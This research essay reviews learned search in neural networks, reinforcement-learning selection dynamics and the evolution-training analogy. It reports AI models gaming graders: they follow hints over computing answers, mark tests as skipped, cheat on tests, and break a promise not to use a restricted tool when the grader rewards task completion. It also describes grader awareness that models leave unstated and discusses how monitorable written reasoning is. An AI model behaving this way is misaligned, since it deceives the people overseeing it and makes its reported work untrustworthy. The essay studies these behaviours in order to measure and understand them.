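In depth-first search, for example, each run then has little to do. The searcher moves to a neighboring point it hasn't visited and writes it down. If there isn't one, it goes back to the previous point and tries another branch. Each step requires only the current position, the list of links and a record of where the search has been.

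Ma and Sojoudi proved that two layers are enough for this. The first layer copies the starting point of each link next to its endpoint, and the second looks up an unvisited endpoint for the current position. A single layer can do it only if its size grows roughly with the square of the number of points, at least on graphs with many links. They also proved that a two-layer model can learn a procedure that works on new graphs through an idealized form of gradient descent on carefully chosen examples.

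Experiments confirm that writing out steps helps. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the route backward from the target, the models solved 20-step problems, the longest in the study, after only 20 training updates. Saparov and colleagues found that small transformers learned depth-first search with a constant number of layers but still struggled with larger graphs.

Internal search and written search can therefore differ greatly within one model. Current reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning, often try one approach in the text, point out a mistake and switch to another. Bush and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 as an example and compare its self-correction to the way the Sokoban agent revises its plans. This evidence is behavioral, so to find out whether an answer depends on the written search, researchers would have to change the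 text and see whether the answer changes.

There is much less evidence of deep search within a single run. GPT-5.4's limit of seven steps applies only to one kind of puzzle, but studies of models during written reasoning also suggest that they don't plan far ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict upcoming tokens from a model's activations. For the next two tokens, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time. Predictions further ahead worked only in tasks where the reasoning followed a regular pattern. A model might still plan in a form that these probes can't detect.

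If models have to write out deep planning, people can monitor it, at least while training doesn't push models to shorten or hide their reasoning. Xu and colleagues see this as a reason for cautious optimism about monitoring, but they don't know whether the limit holds beyond planning tasks.

### When heuristics guide a shallow search

Many of these systems combine search with heuristics. The Sokoban network builds routes from local rules, including a preference for going straight. Leela looks a few moves ahead, but its final choice also depends on general heuristics, which sometimes override a correct result from that lookahead.

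Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at some intermediate layer, but the network's final choice was a different move. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles". Nearly half of them ended in checkmate.

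The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the squares of future moves still had an unusually large effect on the network's output. A probe could predict the player's second move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles that the network solved. But 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network's later layers increasingly favored safe play, so it usually replaced the winning move with a quieter one.

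To test whether this caution was the cause, the researchers changed the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the solve rate from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, although the network failed 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

Training hadn't directly rewarded the mistakes. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93 percent of its weight on average. These positions had probably never come up in training. Caution is a good rule in most games, but the network also applied it in rare positions where its look-ahead had found a better move.

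The full engine's tree search first examines the moves that the network ranks highest. With enough search, the engine still solves the forgotten puzzles, but it takes longer because the last layer favors cautious moves. In puzzles where the network already ranks the right move highest, the last layer helps the search.

Sandmann and colleagues see a similar arrangement in reasoning models. A language model's learned habits determine which lines of reasoning it tries, and reinforcement learning then trains it on the ones that succeed. Reasoning that the model first found by searching in text can therefore become a habit that guides its next search.

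## When does reinforcement learning favor a general strategy over local habits?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model tries a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the model is then updated to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The grader is often a program that checks a final answer or runs tests on code. Researchers call a type of task, together with its grader, an environment.

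A model can do well in an environment through a local habit, such as a trick for one type of puzzle, or through a strategy that works in many environments. A grader that scores only results can't directly reward one over the other, so training favors whichever occurs more often in high-scoring attempts.

### The Price equation

George Price published a general equation for this kind of selection in 1970, to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations. Suppose a population contains several types. Type *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the population and has an amount *z*ᵢ of some trait. After a round of selection its share is *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ, so *w*ᵢ is above 1 for types that became more common. The average of *w* over the original population is 1, because the new shares still add up to 1. The trait may also change within a type by Δ*z*ᵢ, as when offspring differ from their parents.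 The average value of the trait then changes by

Δ*z̄* = Σ *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ) − Σ *p*ᵢ*z*ᵢ

Multiplying out the first sum gives Σ *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ − Σ *p*ᵢ*z*ᵢ, plus a term containing Δ*z*ᵢ. Since the average of *w* is 1, the difference between the two sums is the covariance of *w* and *z*, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The result is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E[*w*Δ*z*]

The first term is selection, which is positive when types with more of the trait become more common. The second is transmission, the average change within types.

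*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for language models. The population consists of every possible pair of a prompt and a response, and each pair's share of the population is its probability. An update to the model changes these probabilities. If the trait is visible in the text, as flattery is, the update doesn't change how much of it a given response contains, so the transmission term is zero and only the selection term remains.

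A trait can therefore spread even if the grader never checks for it. Soubki and colleagues describe this as trait hitchhiking. Similarly, breeders who selected foxes for tameness also got foxes with spotted coats and floppy ears.

For a trait that each response either has or lacks, the covariance between the trait and the reward is

*p*(1 − *p*)(*u* − *v*)

where *p* is the share of responses with the trait, *u* is their average reward and *v* is the average reward of the others. Suppose a model follows a hint in 20 percent of its responses and is right in 75 percent of those, compared with 40 percent of the rest. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.35, or 0.056. If an update sets *w* to 1 plus a tenth of the difference between a response's reward and the average reward, hint-following rises from 20 to 20.56 percent.

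If the model had followed hints in only one response in a thousand, the same advantage would have raised that share by only 0.0035 percentage points, so a rare strategy spreads slowly at first. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer". Hint-following starts to decline if the responses that ignore the hint become right more than 75 percent of the time.

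### When following hints replaces arithmetic

Soubki and colleagues tested this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and multiple-choice questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in a control group, each prompt also included one of the four answers as another person's suggestion. The suggestion was right in 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the training questions, depending on the run. The grader rewarded only correct answers.

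Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question. The researchers then gave the model 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints, and measured how much its answers changed with the hint.

When the hints had been right 10 or 25 percent of the time, the models ended up ignoring them. With four options, a random guess is also right 25 percent of the time, so following those hints was no better than guessing. At 50 percent accuracy, one run in three ended up following almost every wrong hint, and at 75 and 90 percent, two in three did.

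The models that followed hints could have earned more reward. The models trained without hints learned the arithmetic and answered 99 percent of the questions correctly, while a model that follows every hint is right only as often as the hints are. When half the hints are correct, such a model earns about half the available reward.

The training method may help explain why they got stuck. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, compares each response with others to the same question. If all eight responses in a group follow the hint, they get the same reward, so training favors none of them over the others. If only 1 percent of a model's responses still work out the sum, only about 8 percent of groups contain at least one such response. The model in Lange and Sprekeler's bandit task could likewise settle on a fixed choice because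 exploring a little brought no benefit.

The Price equation accounted for the models' growing reliance on hints to within 0.016, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the hint. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the equation follows from its definitions and the researchers calculated *w* by comparing the model before and after each update. They showed that sampled responses are enough to estimate the terms accurately, and they note that the equation accounts for past changes and doesn't forecast new ones.

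Selection also acts on patterns inside a network. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic word problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. They trained only the later layers and measured the features in an earlier one, so a given response always produced the same activity and transmission was again zero. Training generally strengthened features that had accompanied correct answers beforehand and weakened those that had accompanied wrong ones. Most of this change happened within three to five updates, although accuracy kept improving.

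Forecasting takes an extra assumption about how *w* depends on reward. GRPO usually divides each response's advantage over its group by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, *σ*. If *w* changes in proportion to the result, putting reward itself into the Price equation as the trait gives

d*R*/d*t* = *k* × *σ*

where *k* is a constant. Reward rises quickly while some attempts succeed and others fail, and stops rising when they all score the same. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used this equation with a single constant estimated from one training run. Across 318 runs, the predicted and actual gains in the various components of the reward had a correlation of 0.79. With measurements from before reinforcement learning began, a companion equation also predicted whether a given misbehavior would spread or shrink under different reward functions. Beam's developers used these predictions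 to choose filters and rewards that reduced habits such as unnecessary formatting.

### A race between one strategy and many habits

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, uses a similar model to analyze when training should favor a general strategy. Its example is reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what the grader or reward process will score highly and acting on that reasoning. An AI model can earn high rewards without doing this. At the extreme, it could memorize a good action for every situation in training.

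The essay divides attempts into those that involve reward-seeking and those that rely on local skills. Three quantities then determine which kind takes over:

- The skill gap is the difference in success between the two kinds of attempt. A model that works out what a set of tests probably checks may at first pass more often than one that just writes code.
- Learnability is how quickly each kind of attempt improves with practice. A model practices whichever kind it uses, so the more common one also gets more practice.
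- Transfer is how much a change in one environment carries over to the others. It applies separately to the habit of thinking about reward, the skill of doing so successfully, and each local skill.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts with an advantage and the local skills improve too slowly to catch up. It can also become dominant from an equal start if it improves much faster than they do. Otherwise, the local skills catch up while reward-seeking is still rare, and it never spreads.

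Training in more environments can favor a general strategy, such as thinking about reward, over local skills. Suppose a model trains in 100 environments, and 5 percent of any change in how often it thinks about reward in one environment carries over to each of the others. Each environment then gets the full effect of its own training plus 5 percent from each of the other 99, so thinking about reward grows 5.95 times as fast as it would from training in that environment alone. If the local skills don't transfer, each still improves at its original speed. A general strategy that would have lost to local skills in every environment separately can therefore win when the model trains on all of them together. If the local skills transferred just as well, both would speed up equally and the extra environments would give the general strategy no relative advantage.

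The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win. In the essay's calculations, the boundary between winning and losing was nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold reduction in initial frequency multiplies the number of environments needed by roughly the same factor each time. Simulations in which the environments differed gave a similar result, provided that reward-seeking had an average advantage and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

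The conclusion depends on several assumptions that the essay calls unrealistic. It assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, that both kinds can eventually reach a perfect score, and that the effects of transfer are additive. It also assumes that practice at one kind never improves the other, although a model that reasons about a grader still has to write the code. The essay suggests checking these assumptions in small language models built for the purpose, where experimenters could set the skill gap and measure transfer, because too many things happen at once in a real training run.

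A commenter on the essay objected that its model leaves out the resources needed to learn and keep skills. Including them could favor either the general strategy or the local skills. One general strategy might need fewer resources than hundreds of local skills, in which case it should win however rare it was at first. But if reward-seeking works only on top of the local skills, the AI has to learn and keep both, and it might do better to improve the local skills further.

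The cost of using a strategy is easier to add. If reward-seeking reduces the reward by *c* per attempt, perhaps because it takes extra time, the covariance becomes

*p*(1 − *p*)(*u* − *v* − *c*)

Suppose reward-seeking attempts succeed 70 percent of the time, other attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, and running the reward-seeking strategy reduces its advantage by *c* = 0.03. Reward-seeking then has a net advantage of 0.07 and spreads. Once the local skills reach 69 percent, it has a net disadvantage of 0.02 and starts to decline. In the essay's model, both kinds of attempt can end up equally successful, so any positive *c* would eventually put the general strategy at a disadvantage. It would survive only if training ended first or the local skills had already become too rare to improve.

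In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues tested it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. It predicts that more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking, even when total computation stays the same.

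When total computation is fixed, adding environments leaves less practice for each one. If training consists of 100,000 attempts split evenly, a skill that works in only one environment gets 10,000 attempts when there are ten environments, but only 100 when there are a thousand. A strategy that works in all of them can still improve on every attempt. The same logic applies to a result from Raventós and colleagues, who found that transformers stopped relying on remembered answers when trained on more regression tasks.

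### Measuring reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is hard to detect from ordinary behavior, because a model that optimizes for a high score and one that optimizes for helpfulness will act alike whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing models' beliefs about the grader.

Two copies of a model received further training on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader favored a compact way of building lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy then wrote code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preferences over the users'.

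The second party was necessary because, when earlier documents described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style after reading that European law required it, because it inferred that the leadership must support the law.

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints saved at different stages of an o3 training run at OpenAI that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader against both users and OpenAI's leadership more than earlier ones did. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the models' preferences changed comparatively little over training.

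In a test of honesty, a model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, and the other set described the reverse. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
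|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Further training made the model's honesty depend more on what it predicted the grader would favor. The late checkpoint was the most honest of the four under some predictions and the least honest under others.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party. In a set of short programming tasks, each model showed the largest differences for the party it had been trained to please. They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. One of these, based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A weaker cheater based on Kimi K2.5 shifted much less.

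Checking whether a model mentions the grader would have been simpler but less informative. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. In one of the team's examples, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones.

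The o3 results fit the idea that reward-seeking spreads because it works in many environments, but they don't test it, since Højmark and colleagues followed one training run and did not vary the number of environments. The model was also becoming more capable, so it may simply have become better at working out what a grader rewards.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Training had not made Olmo side with the grader more, so reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking. This doesn't show that the o3 result was wrong, because the two models differ in many ways, including how their developers trained them.

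*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, and reports that the version with more training mentioned that it might be under evaluation roughly twice as often. A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior to please the grader.

### Why reward-seeking is only one general strategy

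Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that either can occur without the other. In a well-known example of reward hacking, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles and collect points, though it had no idea what a reward was. A language model might seek reward and still behave as intended if it noticed that it could fake a test result, concluded that the grader would probably catch it, and solved the problem properly.

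Neither is a measure of general intelligence. A reward-seeker needs some general abilities to work out what an unfamiliar grader rewards, but the habit has more to do with what a model aims for than with how much it can do. A mediocre model that always looks for a grading script might score highly on Højmark and colleagues' test, while a model that is excellent at mathematics but never thinks about graders would score zero. The tendency can also depend on context, because a model may reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but never in conversation.

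Many general strategies have nothing to do with graders. As a commenter on *Physics of RL* observed, arithmetic works in a wide range of tasks too. So do checking one's own work and breaking a problem into parts, and training on varied tasks should favor all of these strategies. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied models that learned to rewrite strings of symbols, and they knew exactly what the models had seen beforehand. They concluded that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into new strategies, rather than only making existing skills more common.

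A higher score on a demanding task doesn't show which skill improved. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) examined agents that look up documents to answer questions. Reinforcement learning had raised their accuracy by as much as 32 percentage points. For each question, Selvendran divided four jobs between the trained and untrained versions of an agent: reasoning, deciding whether to search again, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. He tried all 16 ways of dividing the jobs and used the results to calculate how much each job contributed to the improvement.

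Better search queries never accounted for more than 15 percent of the gain. In larger models, and in those that already gave well-formed answers, more of the gain came from better answer extraction. The grader accepted only answers that matched the expected wording exactly, so these agents may have partly learned how to phrase answers for that grader. In smaller models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, the gain depended more on reasoning and the decision to search improving together.

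### Pressure to think less

Developers often want shorter responses, because each token takes time and money to produce. They can subtract a small amount from the reward for each token, so any strategy that a model carries out in writing loses reward with every token it uses. *Physics of RL* leaves out such penalties when it assumes that reward-seeking always increases reward.

A small penalty on tokens can be enough to favor shorter reasoning. In the experiment by Kassenaar and colleagues, a model that chose how long to think used 1,985 fewer tokens per response and lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, any penalty above about 0.007 per 1,000 tokens would make the shorter responses score better on average. The trade-off varies widely between problems. Extra reasoning adds nothing on an easy question, so even a tiny penalty selects against it, but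 on a hard question it may determine whether the model succeeds.

The penalty also matters more as training proceeds. Early on, writing out a general method may be the only way to solve a problem. If the same types of problem keep coming up, the model can learn to recognize them, and writing out the method then adds length but little accuracy. A general strategy could therefore spread and later fade, much as in-context learning did in Singh and colleagues' transformers.

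A model that writes shorter responses may still have the strategy but no longer write it down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's summary of the o3 study, cites a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. According to the full study, this happened even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unstated awareness of graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the internal pattern that represented the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

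Training a model to answer immediately goes further than a penalty. One way to do this is distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. The student can learn to reason the same way if it sees the teacher's written reasoning, but if it sees only questions and final answers, it has to produce in a single pass what the teacher worked out over thousands of tokens. Where the student can learn to do this, it replaces the teacher's search with an amortized policy that goes directly from question to answer.

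This can lose a lot, since the models in Xu and colleagues' route-finding experiments solved much longer problems when they could write out the route. A student that can't learn to do the search in a single pass can still improve its score with any rule that is better than guessing, so it may learn a heuristic instead, as Ye and colleagues' transformers did.

Narrow environments favor local habits even without a penalty on length. The models that followed hints never trained in an environment where the hints were worthless, so training did not discourage the habit. If an environment counts skipped tests as passed, a coding model can learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without reasoning about graders at all. The trick fails under a grader that counts skipped tests as failures.

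The usual remedy is to add such a grader to the training set, and this works against habits tied to one environment. Højmark and colleagues point out that it works less well against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward will also do well with the new one. Training with varied graders can therefore remove narrow shortcuts but leave reward-seeking in place, or even help it spread.

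## How far does evolution resemble training?

Parasites and sea squirts are useful guides to neural networks only where natural selection and gradient descent work alike. On paper, the two processes are close relatives. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes an equation by the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank that covers both:

Δ*θ* = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*

Here *θ* stands for the traits or weights that change, *f* is the push toward better scores, *M* is how strongly each trait or weight responds, *b* is any other steady push, and *ξ* is random noise. Very different processes fit this equation, so whether networks lose general cognition, as some animals did, depends on the details of the process.

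### Paying for idle circuits

An animal spends energy on neurons even when it isn't using them, such as a fly's light-sensing cells at night. A standard network of fixed size does the same number of calculations on every input, whichever circuits it has learned, so a rarely used planning circuit adds no computation. This makes networks less likely than animals to lose general cognition. The circuit does take up capacity, though, and weight decay will shrink it if it isn't needed during training.

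Computation costs developers money, and they can build that cost into training. They can penalize long responses, train a smaller network, or prune a large one by deleting weights that seem to matter little. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, cite evidence that pruning can remove 90 percent of a network's weights with minimal loss of accuracy. But pruning could also remove an ability that the accuracy test didn't measure. Developers can also keep paying for slow reasoning if it is valuable enough, an option that a starving animal doesn't have.

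### A genome too small to list a brain

A genome is too small to list every connection in a large brain, so it has to contain rules for growing one. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. He puts the human brain at about 10^11 neurons with more than 1,000 connections each. Specifying the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full list would take at least 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters, each worth two bits, so the list would be some 600,000 times too long.

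In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues suggest that a limit on genome size favors search, because a genome can encode a way of finding good actions more briefly than it can encode all the actions. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so a network can store the actions themselves. By this argument, networks are more likely than large-brained animals to end up with narrow rules.

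The contrast disappears in the smallest animals. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that a full table of connections among the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* would take roughly 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold about 200 million. If a lineage's brain shrinks far enough, its genome therefore has room to specify every connection, and the bottleneck no longer applies.

Critics think this argument exaggerates the bottleneck's importance. Much of the human genome has no known function, so there seems to be room for more instructions if they would help. Zador notes that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. The limit on genome size is therefore not rigid, but a human genome 40 times as large would still be about 15,000 times too small to list the brain's connections. Selection would also have to keep removing mutations that damage the extra instructions. A better objection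 is that trained networks compress information too. They have a simplicity bias, and a training set too large to memorize pushes them toward general patterns.

A genomic bottleneck doesn't necessarily favor learning, since short rules can encode an instinct as well as a learning procedure. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a small "genomic" network that takes labels for two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They used it to generate a network with 322 times as many weights, which identified 94 percent of handwritten digits correctly before any training of its own. A fully trained network scored about 98 percent. On a harder set of color photographs, a network generated this way also started well but learned no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same accuracy.

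Compression also sped up learning on a new task. When only the first layer was transferred from the photograph task to reading house numbers, the compressed network reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, while the uncompressed one took 4.8. In a simulation of a running cheetah, uncompressed networks typically learned to tumble or slide on their backs, while compressed ones learned to run normally. The bottleneck discouraged some odd strategies, but mostly it produced good inborn skills.

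In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) tried to compress learning by limiting how many different learning rules a network's connections could use. They expected this to help the networks adapt to new situations, but the networks performed poorly. Finding the rules and assigning them to connections at the same time proved difficult.

A more important difference may be that animals don't inherit what their parents learned. Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that each generation's learning is lost at death, so only genetic changes pass to the next one. Midler and Vazquez (2026) simulated this without any compression in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. They trained each network briefly and selected the ones that scored best afterwards. The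 offspring inherited their parents' weights from before the training, with small random changes.

After 4,000 generations, the untrained networks were no better at matching items with their attributes than their earliest ancestors. But they could learn the task in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that hadn't evolved. The journal *eLife* called the study's evidence incomplete, but the results suggest that selection can favor fast learning even when the genome has plenty of room.

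Gradient descent carries the network's weights forward from one update to the next, so it lacks this reason to produce fast learners. Developers can add the pressure by training on many separate episodes, each with new details for the network to work out, as in Lange and Sprekeler's bandit task.

### Who chooses the tasks

A parasite's host provides food and stable surroundings, so the parasite can do without many abilities that its ancestors needed. But an environment with little variety can still require many abilities. In a long-running experiment, populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have lived for decades on a little glucose. *The Origins of Specialization* reports that over the first 2,000 generations, they gained fitness in other environments more often than they lost it. When researchers tested how well one evolved strain could use a range of other substances, they found 171 relative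 improvements and 32 declines. A cell that eats only glucose still has to build all its other components from it, so selection preserved most of its metabolism.

Narrow training may likewise preserve abilities beyond the listed tasks. A model trained only on programming problems still has to understand instructions and do arithmetic. It is more likely to lose abilities that programming never uses.

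Developers also have commercial reasons to widen the list of tasks. A company can sell one general model to programmers, lawyers and chemists, and customers often ask for things that nobody planned. Even small models now cover a wide range. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) started with a Qwen model that had only four billion weights. Before they trained it further, it scored 83.7 percent on reading comprehension, 63.4 percent on chemistry, 61.8 percent on mathematics and 77.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only 20.5 percent on the Countdown number puzzle.

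Customer demand acts as a second round of selection. After training, developers compare whole models, and they can reject a new version or change its training if it has become worse at something customers want. Loss of general ability is therefore less likely in a commercial general-purpose model than in a parasite. But customers pay for results, and a large collection of stored skills may satisfy them as well as flexible reasoning would. Developers also can't reject a model for losing an ability they didn't test.

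### Random changes and calculated ones

Evolution tries random mutations and keeps those that help, while gradient descent calculates how to change each weight. On average, though, random changes can have the same effect. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analyzed a procedure that makes a small random change to every weight in a network. It keeps the change if the error falls and may reject it if the error rises. Averaged over many runs, each step changes the weights by

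−(*βσ*²/2) × ∇*U*

where ∇*U* is the gradient of the error, *σ* is the typical size of the random changes and *β* is how strictly the procedure rejects harmful ones. This is ordinary gradient descent with a step size of *βσ*²/2. The match is exact only for vanishingly small changes, and it doesn't extend to more complicated schemes, such as those with interacting populations.

Unlike an average, a single lineage also accumulates random changes that don't affect its current success, and these can ruin abilities it isn't using. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, concluded that this was the main reason the glucose-fed bacteria became worse at using other nutrients. After 50,000 generations, populations with high mutation rates had lost the most. *The problem of mediocre generalists*, a review of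 specialization in pathogens, notes that an earlier study of the same bacteria found no such difference after 20,000 generations and attributed the losses to trade-offs instead. Random decay may have needed more time to become noticeable.

Researchers can now compare random and calculated changes in language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, adjusted every weight in models with billions of them without calculating gradients. Each round of their method tests 30 randomly altered copies of a model, then moves the model toward the alterations that scored well. Because the model has so many weights and so few copies, most of the movement is random. Hoy and colleagues derived how far the weights should drift:

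distance² ≈ *α*²*dT*/*N*

Here *α* is the step size, *d* is the number of weights, *T* is the number of rounds and *N* is the number of copies. With their settings (*α* = 0.00075, four billion weights and 30 copies), the formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO, the gradient-based method, moved the weights only 1.0 and 1.8 over the same stages of training but reached similar accuracy on the tasks.

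The drift had mixed effects on other abilities. Training on four tasks in turn lowered the MMLU score from 77.5 to 73.8 percent with random changes but raised it to 78.3 percent with GRPO, the gradient method. On a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with random changes and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found a clearer loss in a smaller model. With random changes, its Countdown score nearly stopped improving after about 200 rounds, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, kept falling and ended about 10 percent below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

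These experiments exaggerate the drift in most natural populations, which have far more than 30 members. By Hoy and colleagues' formula, a hundred times as many copies would reduce the distance to a tenth. Even so, gradient training is less likely than evolution to erode an unused ability by chance, because it makes little change to weights that don't affect the score.

Gradients can still damage old abilities by changing weights that several abilities share. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Both methods use gradients, but among models that learned a new task equally well, those trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Models lost more of these abilities the further training shifted their responses on the new task. Training a model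 to imitate very unfamiliar answers therefore risks a greater loss.

### Getting a lost ability back

Whether a lineage can regain an ability depends partly on how the ability was lost. Feral mink probably regained larger brains quickly because the genes for them were still intact. If mutations have disabled a whole set of genes, as in myxozoans that have lost their nerve cells, evolution would have to rebuild the system piece by piece, and each piece would need to be useful.

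Developers can save a copy of a network and return to it later, which no lineage can do. They can also add the neglected task to the training data. A low score may not mean that the network lacks much of the necessary skill. Hoy and colleagues' model went from 20.5 to about 75 percent on Countdown after training on only 200 puzzles. It probably already had some of the skill it needed, much as Midler and Vazquez's evolved networks performed badly until they had a chance to learn.

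However, models don't automatically recover lost abilities. Reinforcement learning can't reward a strategy that the model never tries, which may be why the models that learned to follow hints did not return to arithmetic. A pruned network may be too small to regain the ability. Someone also has to notice the loss, so an ability that the usual tests don't cover could stay missing through several versions. Permanent loss is still much less likely than in animals if developers keep the earlier weights.

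### Two predictions

Suppose one company needs a model to sort parcels on a small battery-powered device, while another is building a frontier model for general use. The comparison with evolution gives different answers for the two:

| | Parcel sorter | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | Strict limits on memory, energy and time | High, but customers pay for useful reasoning |
| Compression | Direct control of the weights, but few weights to store answers in | Direct control, with room for many stored answers |
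| Tasks | One, and it rarely changes | Many, and customers want more |
| Unused abilities | Disappear if developers shrink the model | Mostly survive gradient training |
| Recovery | Requires a larger or different model | Possible from an earlier copy or with more training |

Like a parasite, the parcel sorter has a stable task and a tight energy budget, so it should lose general cognition or never develop it. If the company starts with a general model, most of the loss should come from shrinking the model, not from training it on parcels. An experimenter could check this by giving two copies the same parcel training, shrinking only one, and testing both on unrelated problems. The prediction would be wrong if the full-sized copy lost just as much general ability.

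However, if the device has very little memory but plenty of time, and the parcels vary enormously, a short general procedure might take less space than thousands of special rules. A strict time limit would remove that advantage.

A frontier model should keep its breadth and probably extend it, because its developers choose varied tasks, test the results and can undo many mistakes. It should increasingly use stored skills for familiar tasks, especially if training penalizes long responses, and reason at length mainly about unfamiliar or difficult problems. This prediction would be less credible if successive models improved on their training tasks but got worse at new kinds of problems, even with unlimited time to think.

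## What follows for forecasts of mesa-optimization?

Forecasts that training will produce mesa-optimizers largely date to 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues described conditions that should lead a model to search for ways to achieve an objective of its own. They expected this mainly in systems more advanced than any that existed then. Their case was theoretical because researchers could not yet see inside networks well enough to check it and had no precise general definition of an optimizer.

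### The case for learned search

Hubinger and colleagues assume that good performance takes a minimum amount of optimization, which they measure in bits. One bit halves the set of possible policies, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. The base optimizer can supply all the required bits during training by tuning heuristics, or it can produce a model that supplies some of them at run time by choosing among possible actions.

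As long as developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it, most of the optimization should happen in training. But varied tasks favor models that search when they run, because a heuristic has to work in every situation that might come up, while a model that searches only has to find a good action for the current one. Such a model can also adjust to an unfamiliar situation at once, whereas heuristics stay the same until further training changes them.

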